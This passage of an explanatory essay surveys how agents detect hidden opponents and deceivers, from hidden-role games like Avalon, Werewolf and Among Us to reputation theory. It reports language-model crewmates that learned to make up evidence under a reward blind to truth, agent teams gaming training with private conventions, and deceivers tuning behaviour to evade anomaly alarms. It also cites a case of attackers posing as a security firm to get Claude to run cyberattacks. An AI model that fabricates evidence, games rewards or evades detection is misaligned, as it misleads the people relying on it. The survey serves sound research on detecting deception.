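DeepRole had trained only against itself, so these people were unfamiliar partners, and its correct beliefs are good evidence of inference. However, it judges how likely a move is in a given role by how it would have played that role itself, so a person with an unusual style could mislead it without trying to.

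### What the loyal side can guarantee

Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden-Role Games*, calculated how often the loyal side can win against the best possible opponents. They assume that the opponents know the loyal side's strategy and respond to it perfectly. Without this assumption, the loyal players could agree on a password before the game and expose anyone who didn't know it. Players can also send each other private messages. These are the win rates that the loyal side can guarantee in Avalon:

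| Special roles | Five players | Six players |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 30.0% | 33.3% |
| **Merlin** | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| **Merlin, with one spy hidden from Merlin** | 41.0% | 52.5% |
| **Merlin, with both spies hidden from Merlin** | 27.8% | 29.1% |

The results in the Merlin row follow from the Assassin's odds of guessing correctly. With three loyal players, the Assassin can find Merlin one time in three by guessing at random, so the loyal side can't win more than two thirds of games. It can guarantee exactly two thirds, so it must be able to win the missions every time without giving the Assassin any clue. With six players, four are loyal, and the limit becomes three quarters.

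As loyal players, copies of DeepRole playing together won only 34.4% of their games, and people playing together won 40.3%. These results suggest that loyal players could gain a great deal from better communication, but they are not a fair measure of how well either group played, because neither had private messages.

The best way for loyal players to communicate would be to report what they know to a trusted mediator, which recommends a move to everyone. The players have no real mediator, but they can simulate one with a cryptographic protocol as long as the opponents are a minority. This would not look much like conversation, and Carminati and colleagues expect that people would find most of the resulting strategies incomprehensible.

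They also proved a result for hidden-role games in general. Suppose a group of n players includes k opponents, fewer than half, and every choice of opponents is equally likely. If the loyal side would be certain to win with all the roles public, it can win with probability at least 1/(n choose k) when the roles are hidden, by picking one possible set of opponents in advance and playing as if that guess were right. With two opponents among five players, that is at least a 10% chance. No better guarantee holds for all such games, because in some of them the players get no evidence and must guess the teams. In Avalon, votes and missions supply evidence, which helps explain why the loyal side can do better.

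A small piece of shared information can remove the uncertainty about whom to trust. Suppose three players, one of them an opponent, elect a leader, and the two loyal players win if the leader is loyal. The opponent can imitate them, so they win at most two-thirds of the time. Now suppose one loyal player's card has a red dot and the other's has a blue dot, and everyone announces a colour. If the opponent says "red", only one player has said "blue", and that player must be loyal. The same reasoning works if the opponent says "blue". The loyal players now win every time, without having learned anything about how opponents behave.

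### When any teammate may turn

Avalon players know that there are exactly two spies, but a team of robots may have no hostile member, or it may have one because of a fault or an intruder. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, modelled this problem as a game in which players are uncertain about one another's types. Chance makes each team member cooperative or adversarial at the start of an episode, and the cooperative members must work out which of the others they can rely on.

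The team can prepare for this in two ways. Both consider the worst that an adversary of each type θ could do, and call the resulting reward V(θ):

- An *ex ante* policy maximises the average of V(θ), weighted by the probabilities p(θ) from before the episode.
- An *ex interim* policy maximises the same average, weighted by the updated probabilities p(θ | history).

Suppose a robot earns 3 points for carrying a small load alone and 10 for carrying a large one with a teammate. A compromised teammate drops the load, which loses the robot 20 points. If one teammate in four is compromised, sharing the load earns 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 2.5 points on average. A robot that treats every teammate as the average case will therefore always work alone and earn 3. A robot that updates its belief until it is almost sure whether its teammate is compromised can share loads with loyal teammates and work alone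 otherwise. Its average then approaches 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 3 = 8.25.

Li and colleagues proved that, as time goes to infinity, the updating policy does at least as well as the other policy against the worst adversary, because its belief converges to the truth. The proof does not cover short episodes.

An agent can't apply Bayes' rule exactly because it doesn't know the other agents' policies. Li and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to estimate the types from an agent's own history. The network received the true types as answers during training but not in the test. The team of agents also trained against an adversary that learned faster than the team did, to prepare for strong attacks. For the main test, the researchers froze the team's policy and trained a new adversary to control each member in turn.

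The experiments used a simple matrix game, a food-gathering task and a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. Across several kinds of disruption, including random moves and corrupted observations, the updating team earned on average 5.81%, 5.88% and 25.45% more than the comparison methods in the three environments. These figures do not isolate the benefit of updating beliefs, because only one of the comparison methods was the *ex ante* version of the same algorithm.

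The StarCraft battles suggest how the belief helps. In one *ex ante* team, an adversary moved forward as if to help, and two damaged teammates retreated, apparently expecting it to cover them. This left a third teammate exposed, and the enemy destroyed it. The updating team made better use of its members, and against the worst adversary it did about as well as a version that knew the adversary's identity. However, there was never more than one adversary, and it could not change sides during an episode.

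### Learning from accusations

DeepRole and the robot teams watched what others did. In most hidden-role games, people also accuse each other, defend themselves and lie. Checking each message, as filters in robot teams do, is difficult in these games because a player can sincerely accuse the wrong person.

Xu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Strategic Language Agents in the Werewolf Game*, applied counterfactual regret minimization to conversation. In Werewolf, hidden werewolves kill a player each night, and the group votes each day on whom to expel. There are too many possible sentences to calculate a regret for each, so the researchers sorted a language model's statements into groups with similar meanings. They calculated regrets for these groups, trained the model to make statements that fitted the resulting strategy, and repeated the process with its new statements.

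Over three rounds of this training, the village side's accuracy at identifying werewolves rose from 59% to 72%. But its win rate against a fixed opponent rose only from 18% to 27%, while the werewolf side's rose from 54% to 73%. The training improved both detection and deception, and the werewolf side still won much more often.

In *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Sarkar, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave the loyal side more direct help. They built a text version of *Among Us*, in which four crewmates do tasks in a grid of rooms while one impostor tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room. When someone finds a body, the survivors discuss who did it and vote to eject a suspect.

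Winning and losing give a language model little information about which of its messages helped. Sarkar and colleagues therefore added two training signals:

- For listening, the model had to name the impostor before the discussion and after each message, and its training loss was −log(probability it gave to the true impostor).
- For speaking, a crewmate earned a reward equal to the change in the living crewmates' total belief in the true impostor.

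If three crewmates assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 to the true impostor before a message, and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 after it, the speaker earns the increase in their sum, 1.8 − 1.0 = 0.8. A message that shifts their suspicion to an innocent player earns a negative reward.

The untrained models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, won less than 20% of games as crewmates. The smaller model won more often after ordinary reinforcement learning but still voted almost at random. Adding the listening and speaking signals doubled that win rate, with most of the gain coming from listening. The crewmates still won between 51% and 56% of games against impostors trained to beat them.

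The crewmates learned to accuse suspects and describe where they had seen them. They also made up evidence when it helped convince the others. The speaking reward encourages this because it depends on whether crewmates believe the right thing, regardless of whether the speaker told the truth. Crewmates who had not seen the murder tended to support whatever others claimed, and impostors exploited this by making their own accusations.

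### Reading others and influencing them

*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) more fully separates reading, which is inferring hidden roles from what others say and do, from influence, which is changing how others vote. When the researchers rewarded models only for winning, the results were erratic. In Werewolf, the win rate reached about 88% during training and then fell back to 38%.

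Rewards for the separate skills worked better. For reading, the model had to identify each player's team in Avalon, or the werewolves in Werewolf, from the record of a game. For influence in Avalon, the other players voted on a team, read the model's message and voted again. The model earned a reward if the message moved the vote in the intended direction. In One Night Werewolf, a shorter game, the model helped a hidden werewolf by directing votes towards someone else. The table gives reading scores from early and late in training, and the gain in each influence task:

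| Model | Reading, Avalon | Reading, Werewolf | Influence, Avalon | Influence, One Night Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | 55% → 78% | 46% → 65% | +21.3% | +11.8% |
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 65% → 71% | 47% → 65% | +12.5% | +3.2% |
| **Qwen3-4B** | 62% → 70% | 33% → 44% | +10.6% | +2.1% |
| **GLM-4-9B** | 58% → 69% | 29% → 50% | +18.1% | +5.8% |
| **DeepSeek-7B** | – | 29% → 38% | +16.3% | +28.7% |

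The Avalon reading scores are less impressive than they look, since an agent that called everyone loyal in a five-player game would classify 60% of the players correctly. A better sign of inference is how Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy changed during a game. Early in training, it fell from 58% at the first mission to 41% at the third, so the extra evidence seemed to make its judgments worse. By the end of training, it rose from 71% to 80% between the same missions.

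Players that try to influence others without working out their roles can hurt their own side, because they can persuade the whole group to suspect the wrong person. Before any training, Zhang and colleagues tried prompts that told models on the village side to infer roles, to plan how to influence others, or to do both. With Qwen3-4B, the village side won 21% of games without these instructions, 12% with the influence prompt alone, 30% with the role-inference prompt alone, and 34% with both.

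The researchers then trained all the players on one side together, with rewards for both skills. The trained side's win rate rose from about 25% to nearly 100% in six-player Werewolf, from about 10% to at least 95% in the nine-player version, and from almost zero to between 65% and 75% in Avalon. In nine-player Werewolf, the trained village side still won between 72% and 96% of games when the werewolves were played by nine language models it had not faced in training.

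### How many lies do models catch?

In Agarwal, Rana and colleagues (2025), *WOLF*, language models played 100 eight-player games of Werewolf without special training. After each statement, the speaker privately reported whether it was deceptive, and the other players judged it without seeing the report. The paper gives these counts:

| Speaker's own report | Others judged it deceptive | Others judged it honest |
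|---|---|---|
| **Deceptive** | 702 | 526 |
| **Honest** | 213 | 270 |

The players caught 57% of the deceptive statements, but they also wrongly called 44% of the honest ones deceptive. About 77% of their accusations were correct by the speakers' own account. A player that called every statement deceptive would have been nearly as precise, because 72% of all the judgements concerned deceptive statements.

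The paper leaves unclear how often the models deceived. Its summary gives a rate of 31% of turns for werewolves, but its results table counts 56 of their 74 statements (76%) as deceptive. The summary also mentions 7,320 statements, compared with 324 in the results. Agarwal and colleagues do not name the language model, so the figures are weak evidence about current models.

The villagers reported that 71% of their own statements were deceptive, almost as high a rate as the werewolves'. Withholding information counted as deception, and loyal players often have good reason to do that. The Doctor, a loyal player who can protect someone each night, attracted more suspicion on average than the werewolves. Recognising a deceptive statement is therefore a different skill from recognising an opponent. The werewolves won 70 games and the villagers won 10, with no winner declared in the rest.

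### Social inference or familiarity with the game

An agent can win a hidden-role game with little understanding of the other players, since some of its advantage may come from the rules. Once an Avalon player is sure who the two spies are, for example, it knows that everyone else is loyal. In a group with an unknown number of opponents, finding two of them would not show that the rest are loyal.

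Agents that train together can also develop private conventions for recognising each other. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, some teams learned to stay silent during discussions and vote out the impostor, who was the only one to speak. Others learned to stay in the starting room and eject anyone who left. These teams won almost every game at first, but their conventions would have failed if the impostor had known them or if one crewmate had not known them. Like the coloured dots on the cards, the conventions identified the opponent without any evidence of hostile behaviour. The researchers prevented this by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed, so the others could not rely on it to follow a private convention.

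The near-perfect results of Zhang and colleagues have a similar weakness. In the test with new opponents, one trained model played all the villagers and a different model played all the werewolves, so a villager might have recognised a werewolf by its writing style. Villagers can't have identified every role this way, because their role predictions scored only 0.52 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. But villagers that share a model may also vote together easily, which would help them win even when their suspicions are only roughly right.

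Neither set of experiments shows transfer to new games. Sarkar and colleagues changed the map, the number of tasks and the number of players, and the trained crewmates kept their advantage. Zhang and colleagues changed the opponents. Both results rule out simple memorisation, but an agent could pass either test with habits that work only in *Among Us* or Werewolf.

A stricter test would draw loyal players and opponents from the same mixture of models, so that agents couldn't identify opponents by their style, and would use a game that the agents had not trained on. The agents would also have to work out whether there was an opponent at all. Li and colleagues included this last condition by requiring teams to work well both with one adversary and with none.

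## Deceivers who behave like cooperators

In Avalon, a spy who chooses success on a mission leaves the same record as a loyal player. The loyal side gets evidence because spies usually have to sabotage missions to win. In other settings, a deceiver may need to betray its partner only once, and until then it can act as a cooperator would.

No method of reading behaviour can expose such a deceiver in advance. If it cooperates as often as a cooperator, and in the same circumstances, every move is equally likely from either type, so Bayes' rule leaves the odds unchanged however many rounds an agent observes. The message filters of Mitchell and colleagues had the same limit, because a capable liar can send messages that look just like honest ones.

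### Near-perfect imitation

An imperfect imitation does leave evidence, but it may build up very slowly. Suppose a partner cooperates with probability p, and the agent wants to rule out the rival hypothesis that it cooperates with probability q. Each round changes the logarithm of the odds, and the average change per round is

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence again, in a new role. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, explain that the average log-likelihood ratio per observation converges to this value as observations accumulate. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and odds of 20 to 1 correspond to about 3 nats. If the partner's true rate of cooperation is 0.9, the agent needs roughly this many rounds to reach 20 to 1, starting from even odds:

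| Rival hypothesis | Nats per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0.3** | 0.79 | 4 |
| **0.6** | 0.23 | 13 |
| **0.8** | 0.037 | 82 |
| **0.85** | 0.011 | 275 |
| **0.9** | 0 | Never |

Ruling out a cooperation rate of 0.85 takes about 73 times as many rounds as ruling out a rate of 0.3. The figures are similar if the partner really is an imitator that cooperates 85% of the time. The agent needs about 245 rounds to recognise it. Over those rounds the imitator defects about 37 times, while a cooperator would defect about 25 times.

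A careful deceiver could also match the rate of 0.9 exactly and save its defections for the rounds with the most at stake, like the driver who delivers cheap parcels and steals jewellery. An agent that only counts defections would never notice, so it would have to compare the partner's behaviour at high and low stakes.

An agent can learn to predict a partner's behaviour without ever learning the partner's type. Mailath and Samuelson describe a firm that chooses high or low effort in each period, and customers who buy its customised product only if they think high effort is likely enough. Customers initially give a 1% chance to the firm being a type that always chooses high effort. If a selfish firm chooses high effort every time, the customers' prediction errors add up to at most −ln 0.01, or 4.6 nats, over all future periods. Each period in which they consider high effort no more likely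 than low adds at least 0.69 nats, so there can be at most six such periods. After those, customers expect high effort and get it, though they may never find out whether the firm is committed to it.

Noisy observation makes a false reputation harder to keep. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied players who see each other's actions only through unreliable signals. A selfish player that has convinced its partners it is committed to good behaviour has reason to cheat a little, because they blame bad signals on the noise. The cheating changes how often bad signals appear, and in the long run the partners almost certainly learn the truth. But this can take a very long time. In the model of *Dynamic Deception* (2016), where an informed player gradually uses up its advantage, the expected time until the truth is fully revealed is infinite.

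### Why a selfish player imitates a cooperator

This limit matters more because selfish players can have reason to imitate cooperators. In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982) showed that a small doubt about a player's type can give that player such a reason in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. With the payoffs from the first section, for example, players get 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and its partner gets −0.5.

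If both players are selfish and both know it, neither ever cooperates. In the last round, each player does better by defecting, whatever has happened before. Nothing they do in the second-to-last round can change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Now suppose Alice is selfish, but Bob thinks there is a 10% chance that she can only play tit-for-tat. If she defects after Bob has cooperated, he knows that she isn't playing tit-for-tat, and both defect for the rest of the game. Alice therefore gets at most 1.5 points from that moment on.

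If she keeps up the imitation, Bob has a good reason to cooperate. By cooperating until she defects, he has a 10% chance of earning a point in every remaining round and risks losing only half a point. A tit-for-tat player never falls more than 2 points behind its partner, so Alice shares in whatever Bob earns. Kreps and colleagues' argument gives her at least 0.1(n − 2) − 3.5 points from imitation when n rounds remain. This is more than 1.5 whenever n is above 52. For other payoffs the threshold is

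n > (2a − 4b)/q + 2

where a is the lone defector's payoff, b is the lone cooperator's, and q is the chance that Alice is a tit-for-tat player.

In a game of 1,000 rounds, Alice therefore plays tit-for-tat without exception for at least the first 948. If Bob understands her incentives, he learns nothing from this and still thinks there is only a 10% chance that she is a true tit-for-tat player. A learner that expected selfish players to defect often would by then be almost certain that she was a friend. The threshold is cautious. For one set of payoffs, it allows for defection in the last ten rounds, although defection should occur only in the last round.

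Meanwhile, both players really do cooperate. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which either player defects has a limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game, so in a long game both earn close to 1 point per round. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues claim that nobody can fake conditional cooperation without practising it, which is true for this stretch of the game.

Judging Alice by her record fails in the last round, where a selfish Alice defects however good that record is. If the stakes are equal throughout, Bob loses little compared with the hundreds of points he has already earned. He should worry more if the final stake is much larger than the earlier ones, because a good record doesn't guarantee cooperation in that round and a deceiver may have been cooperating just to reach it. In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) modelled agents who become credible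 by giving accurate information or useful service, and identified situations in which they benefit from exploiting their reputation.

A selfish player can benefit from imitating a cooperator even when the other player isn't fooled. Suppose Bob knows that Alice is selfish, but Alice is not sure that he knows. She still imitates tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving him, and he pretends to be deceived because he earns more that way. Kreps and colleagues also considered players who each suspect that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. These suspicions can sustain cooperation until the last few rounds, but both players must have them, and even then cooperation is not guaranteed.

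People seem to behave roughly as the 1982 model predicts, according to laboratory tests in Andreoni and Miller's *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. The outcome can be worse when strategies spread through their success instead of being chosen with foresight. In the evolutionary simulations in Nachbar's *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (1989), partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors wiped it out.

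### Noticing deception without understanding it

An agent using Bayes' rule cannot tell from the rule alone that its list of hypotheses leaves out the true one, as with the observer that overlooked the charging point. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) introduces ℵ-IPOMDP (read "aleph"), which adds a separate check. It lets an agent detect that a partner fits none of its models, even if the agent cannot work out what the partner is doing.

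They tested it in an ultimatum game of 12 rounds. In each round, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver refuses, both get nothing. The receiver knows of senders that make random offers and senders that try to keep as much as they can. It refuses low offers from greedy senders to get higher ones later, but accepts anything from a random sender, since refusing would not change the next offer.

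A more sophisticated sender can simulate this reasoning and exploit it. It makes one generous offer, which a greedy sender would hardly ever make, and then offers very little. The receiver concludes that the offers are random and accepts them all. The low offers do not count against this hypothesis, because a random sender is equally likely to make any particular sequence of offers. Still, a random sender would make eleven offers of 0.2 or less in a row only about once in 1.6 million games.

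The alarm consists of two tests, which the receiver applies to each type of sender it knows:

1. **Behaviour.** The receiver simulates many sequences of offers from that type and checks whether the real sequence looks typical. In this game it does so by compressing them all with gzip, a common file-compression program. Offers that repeat too often compress too well.
2. **Reward.** The receiver checks whether its total earnings fall within the range it would expect from that type.

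The receiver permanently rules out any type that fails either test. If no types are left, it stops relying on its beliefs and switches to a protective policy. In the ultimatum game, this policy is a "grim trigger", which refuses every further offer. In a zero-sum game, it is the minimax strategy, which makes the worst possible outcome as good as it can be.

Alon and colleagues let the deceiver know how the alarm worked. It still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and pay the receiver more to avoid setting off the alarm. At one pair of settings, the ratio of the deceiver's earnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40%. A greedier deceiver often preferred not to deal with the receiver, because the offers that would avoid the alarm were not worth making.

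The zero-sum game had two possible payoff tables, and only the row player could know which one was in force. The row player used misleading moves to make the column player choose badly, which opened an average gap of 7 points. A column player with a deeper model of its opponent recognized the bluff and used it against the row player. When Alon and colleagues gave the row player the alarm, it detected its opponent's odd behavior and switched to minimax, which in this game meant playing honestly. Both players then earned 0.

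The 40% figure measures how equally the players shared the money, not how much the receiver gained. Refusing every offer can make the outcome more equal while leaving both players poorer. Against one deceiver, some settings cut the receiver's reward by more than half. Strict settings also treated truly random senders as deceivers, so the receiver gave up money when nobody was trying to deceive it. No single setting worked best against all the senders. The alarm could also go off when the receiver had a wrong model of an honest partner, which Alon and colleagues compare to paranoia.

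*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) distinguishes camouflage and conditioned habits from tactical deception, which depends on what the deceiver thinks its target will believe. The two tests cannot make this distinction. An agent may not need it if it is only protecting its next payoff, but it would be useful for deciding whether to deal with the same partner again.

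*AVCORP* (2026) argues the opposite, that a detector must model what a speaker wants others to believe, and why. It gives the example of attackers who told Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity firm and were testing defences. Claude then carried out their cyberattacks. Alon and colleagues' tests need a series of moves or rewards, so they would be of little use on a single request like this. They are more useful in long dealings with a partner whose motives are unclear. Even there, a deceiver that imitates a known type exactly until the last round passes both tests, and by then it is too late to refuse further offers.

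### When better detection does not help cooperators

A detector that catches only crude defectors can also make room for subtler ones. Szolnoki and Perc (2014), in *Costly hide and seek pays*, simulated a population with three strategies:

- Conditional cooperators detect plain defectors with probability p and refuse to cooperate with them.
- Plain defectors always defect and make no effort to hide it.
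- Deceitful defectors pay a cost c in every meeting to pass as cooperators, and nobody can detect them.

Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who exploits a cooperator gets 1 + r, before any deduction for deceit, and the cooperator loses r. Players on a grid play with their four neighbours and tend to copy those with higher payoffs.

With r = 0.3 and c = 0.2, raising p eventually reduced the number of plain defectors but barely changed the share of cooperators, because deceitful defectors replaced the plain ones. Plain defectors earn more because they give up no payoff for a disguise, so their presence had limited the number of deceitful defectors. With r = 0.7, cooperators could take over the whole grid at an intermediate p, but at higher values deceitful defectors survived alongside them.

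Raising the cost of deceit could also increase the share of deceitful defectors. This happened at first with r = 0.3 and perfect detection of plain defectors. The higher cost hurt the plain defectors most, because part of their payoff came from exploiting the deceitful ones. A higher cost reduced deceit only after the plain defectors had died out.

These results concern which strategies spread through a population. They do not show that an individual would gain by becoming worse at spotting defectors. They also depend on the assumption that cooperators can never see through a disguise.

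### Making imitation expensive

In the same model, when everyone meets at random, a deceitful defector earns more than a cooperator only if the disguise costs less than the extra gain from defecting. That gain is r − c against a cooperator or another deceitful defector. It is smaller against a plain defector, because cooperators can detect plain defectors and avoid the loss.

A costly signal uses this principle. Suppose stolen goods are worth 8 points to a thief and an honest driver earns 1 point per delivery. A licence that costs 9 points keeps out anyone who plans to steal on the first job. But an honest driver needs nine deliveries to earn back the fee, so the licence also keeps out those who want only occasional work. It also does not stop a thief willing to make ten honest deliveries first.

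A deposit of 9 points that the driver loses after a theft would deter the patient thief too, because the driver can still lose it on the last job. It costs an honest driver less than a licence because the driver gets it back. However, someone trustworthy has to hold the deposit and determine whether a theft took place.

### Small tests before large stakes

Another remedy is to begin with a small risk. In *Starting Small*, Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2016) had people play a prisoner's dilemma twice with the same partner. In each round, a player could take a set number of tokens or give the partner three times as many. The set numbers for the two rounds added up to 10. Pairs earned the most when roughly a third of this total was at stake in the first round.

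The first stake must not be too small, however. Cooperating in the first round costs a selfish player x₁ tokens and may earn it 3x₂ in the second. Imitating a cooperator therefore pays if it raises the partner's chance of cooperating in the second round by more than x₁/(3x₂). This threshold is 33 percentage points with equal stakes, 22 with stakes of 4 and 6, and less than 4 with stakes of 1 and 9. In the last case, almost any selfish player would cooperate at first, so early cooperation would be little more informative than cheap talk.

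When players could propose the stakes themselves, they moved towards the same division and earned more from it than pairs who had received it at random. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that the choice of stakes may show that a player intends to cooperate, but they leave the question open.

In longer relationships, the stakes can grow gradually. *Starting Small and Commitment* analyses partnerships in which the players jointly set the stakes. In the most efficient equilibria, good and bad types separate quickly, and two good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they were at the start. A research summary in the grants database Grantome explains that low early stakes may induce a bad partner to cheat while it can do little harm, and gives phased arms reductions as an example. This works only if a bad partner doesn't gain too much by waiting. A deceiver that values next month's gains at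 90% of this month's would rather steal 10 points now than 11 next month, unless it earns something by cooperating in the meantime. If the stake doubles each month, it will wait. Slower growth gives better protection, but honest partners spend longer dealing in small amounts.

The agent can also avoid revealing which round will be last. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* proves that even a slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds makes cooperation possible. But hiding the last round offers little protection if the partner can recognise the largest stake when it arrives.

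### Outside verification

A deceiver controls its own behaviour but may not control a public register or an inspector's report. Mailath and Samuelson consider signals that depend on a player's type and not on its actions. Suppose each report correctly distinguishes a reliable type from a selfish one with probability 1 − α, independently of earlier reports. It then provides on average

(1 − 2α) ln((1 − α)/α)

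nats of evidence. Reports that are right 80% of the time provide 0.83 nats each, so the agent needs about four to reach odds of 20 to 1. Reports that are right 60% of the time provide 0.08 nats, and it needs about 37. Exact imitation provides none at all, so even a poor inspector is better than a perfect record of behaviour.

Good behaviour can still offset weak reports. In the firm example, customers who expect low effort revise their opinion sharply when they see high effort. Mailath and Samuelson show that a patient selfish firm can still count on some benefit from its false reputation if the reports are noisy enough. The theory no longer guarantees any benefit once the reports are right more than about 78% of the time. However, inspections cost money, and they lose their value if the deceiver can influence the inspector.

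### Limiting the loss

An agent that cannot rule out betrayal can make it cheaper. Suppose the agent with goods for the depot can buy insurance for 1 point, which pays 3 points if the stranger steals them. With insurance, it ends up with 9 points after an honest delivery and 2 after a theft, compared with 10 and 0 without it. Walking still earns 4. The best choice depends on the chance that the stranger is honest:

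| Chance of an honest delivery | Best choice |
|---|---|
| **Below 29%** | Walk |
| **29% to 67%** | Accept with insurance |
| **Above 67%** | Accept without insurance |

Insurance makes it worth dealing with strangers the agent would otherwise refuse, but it wastes a point on every honest delivery. A patient thief can also exploit the table by making enough honest deliveries to raise the agent's estimate above 67%, at which point the agent drops the insurance. To protect itself, the agent has to keep insuring its most valuable loads even when a driver's record is perfect.
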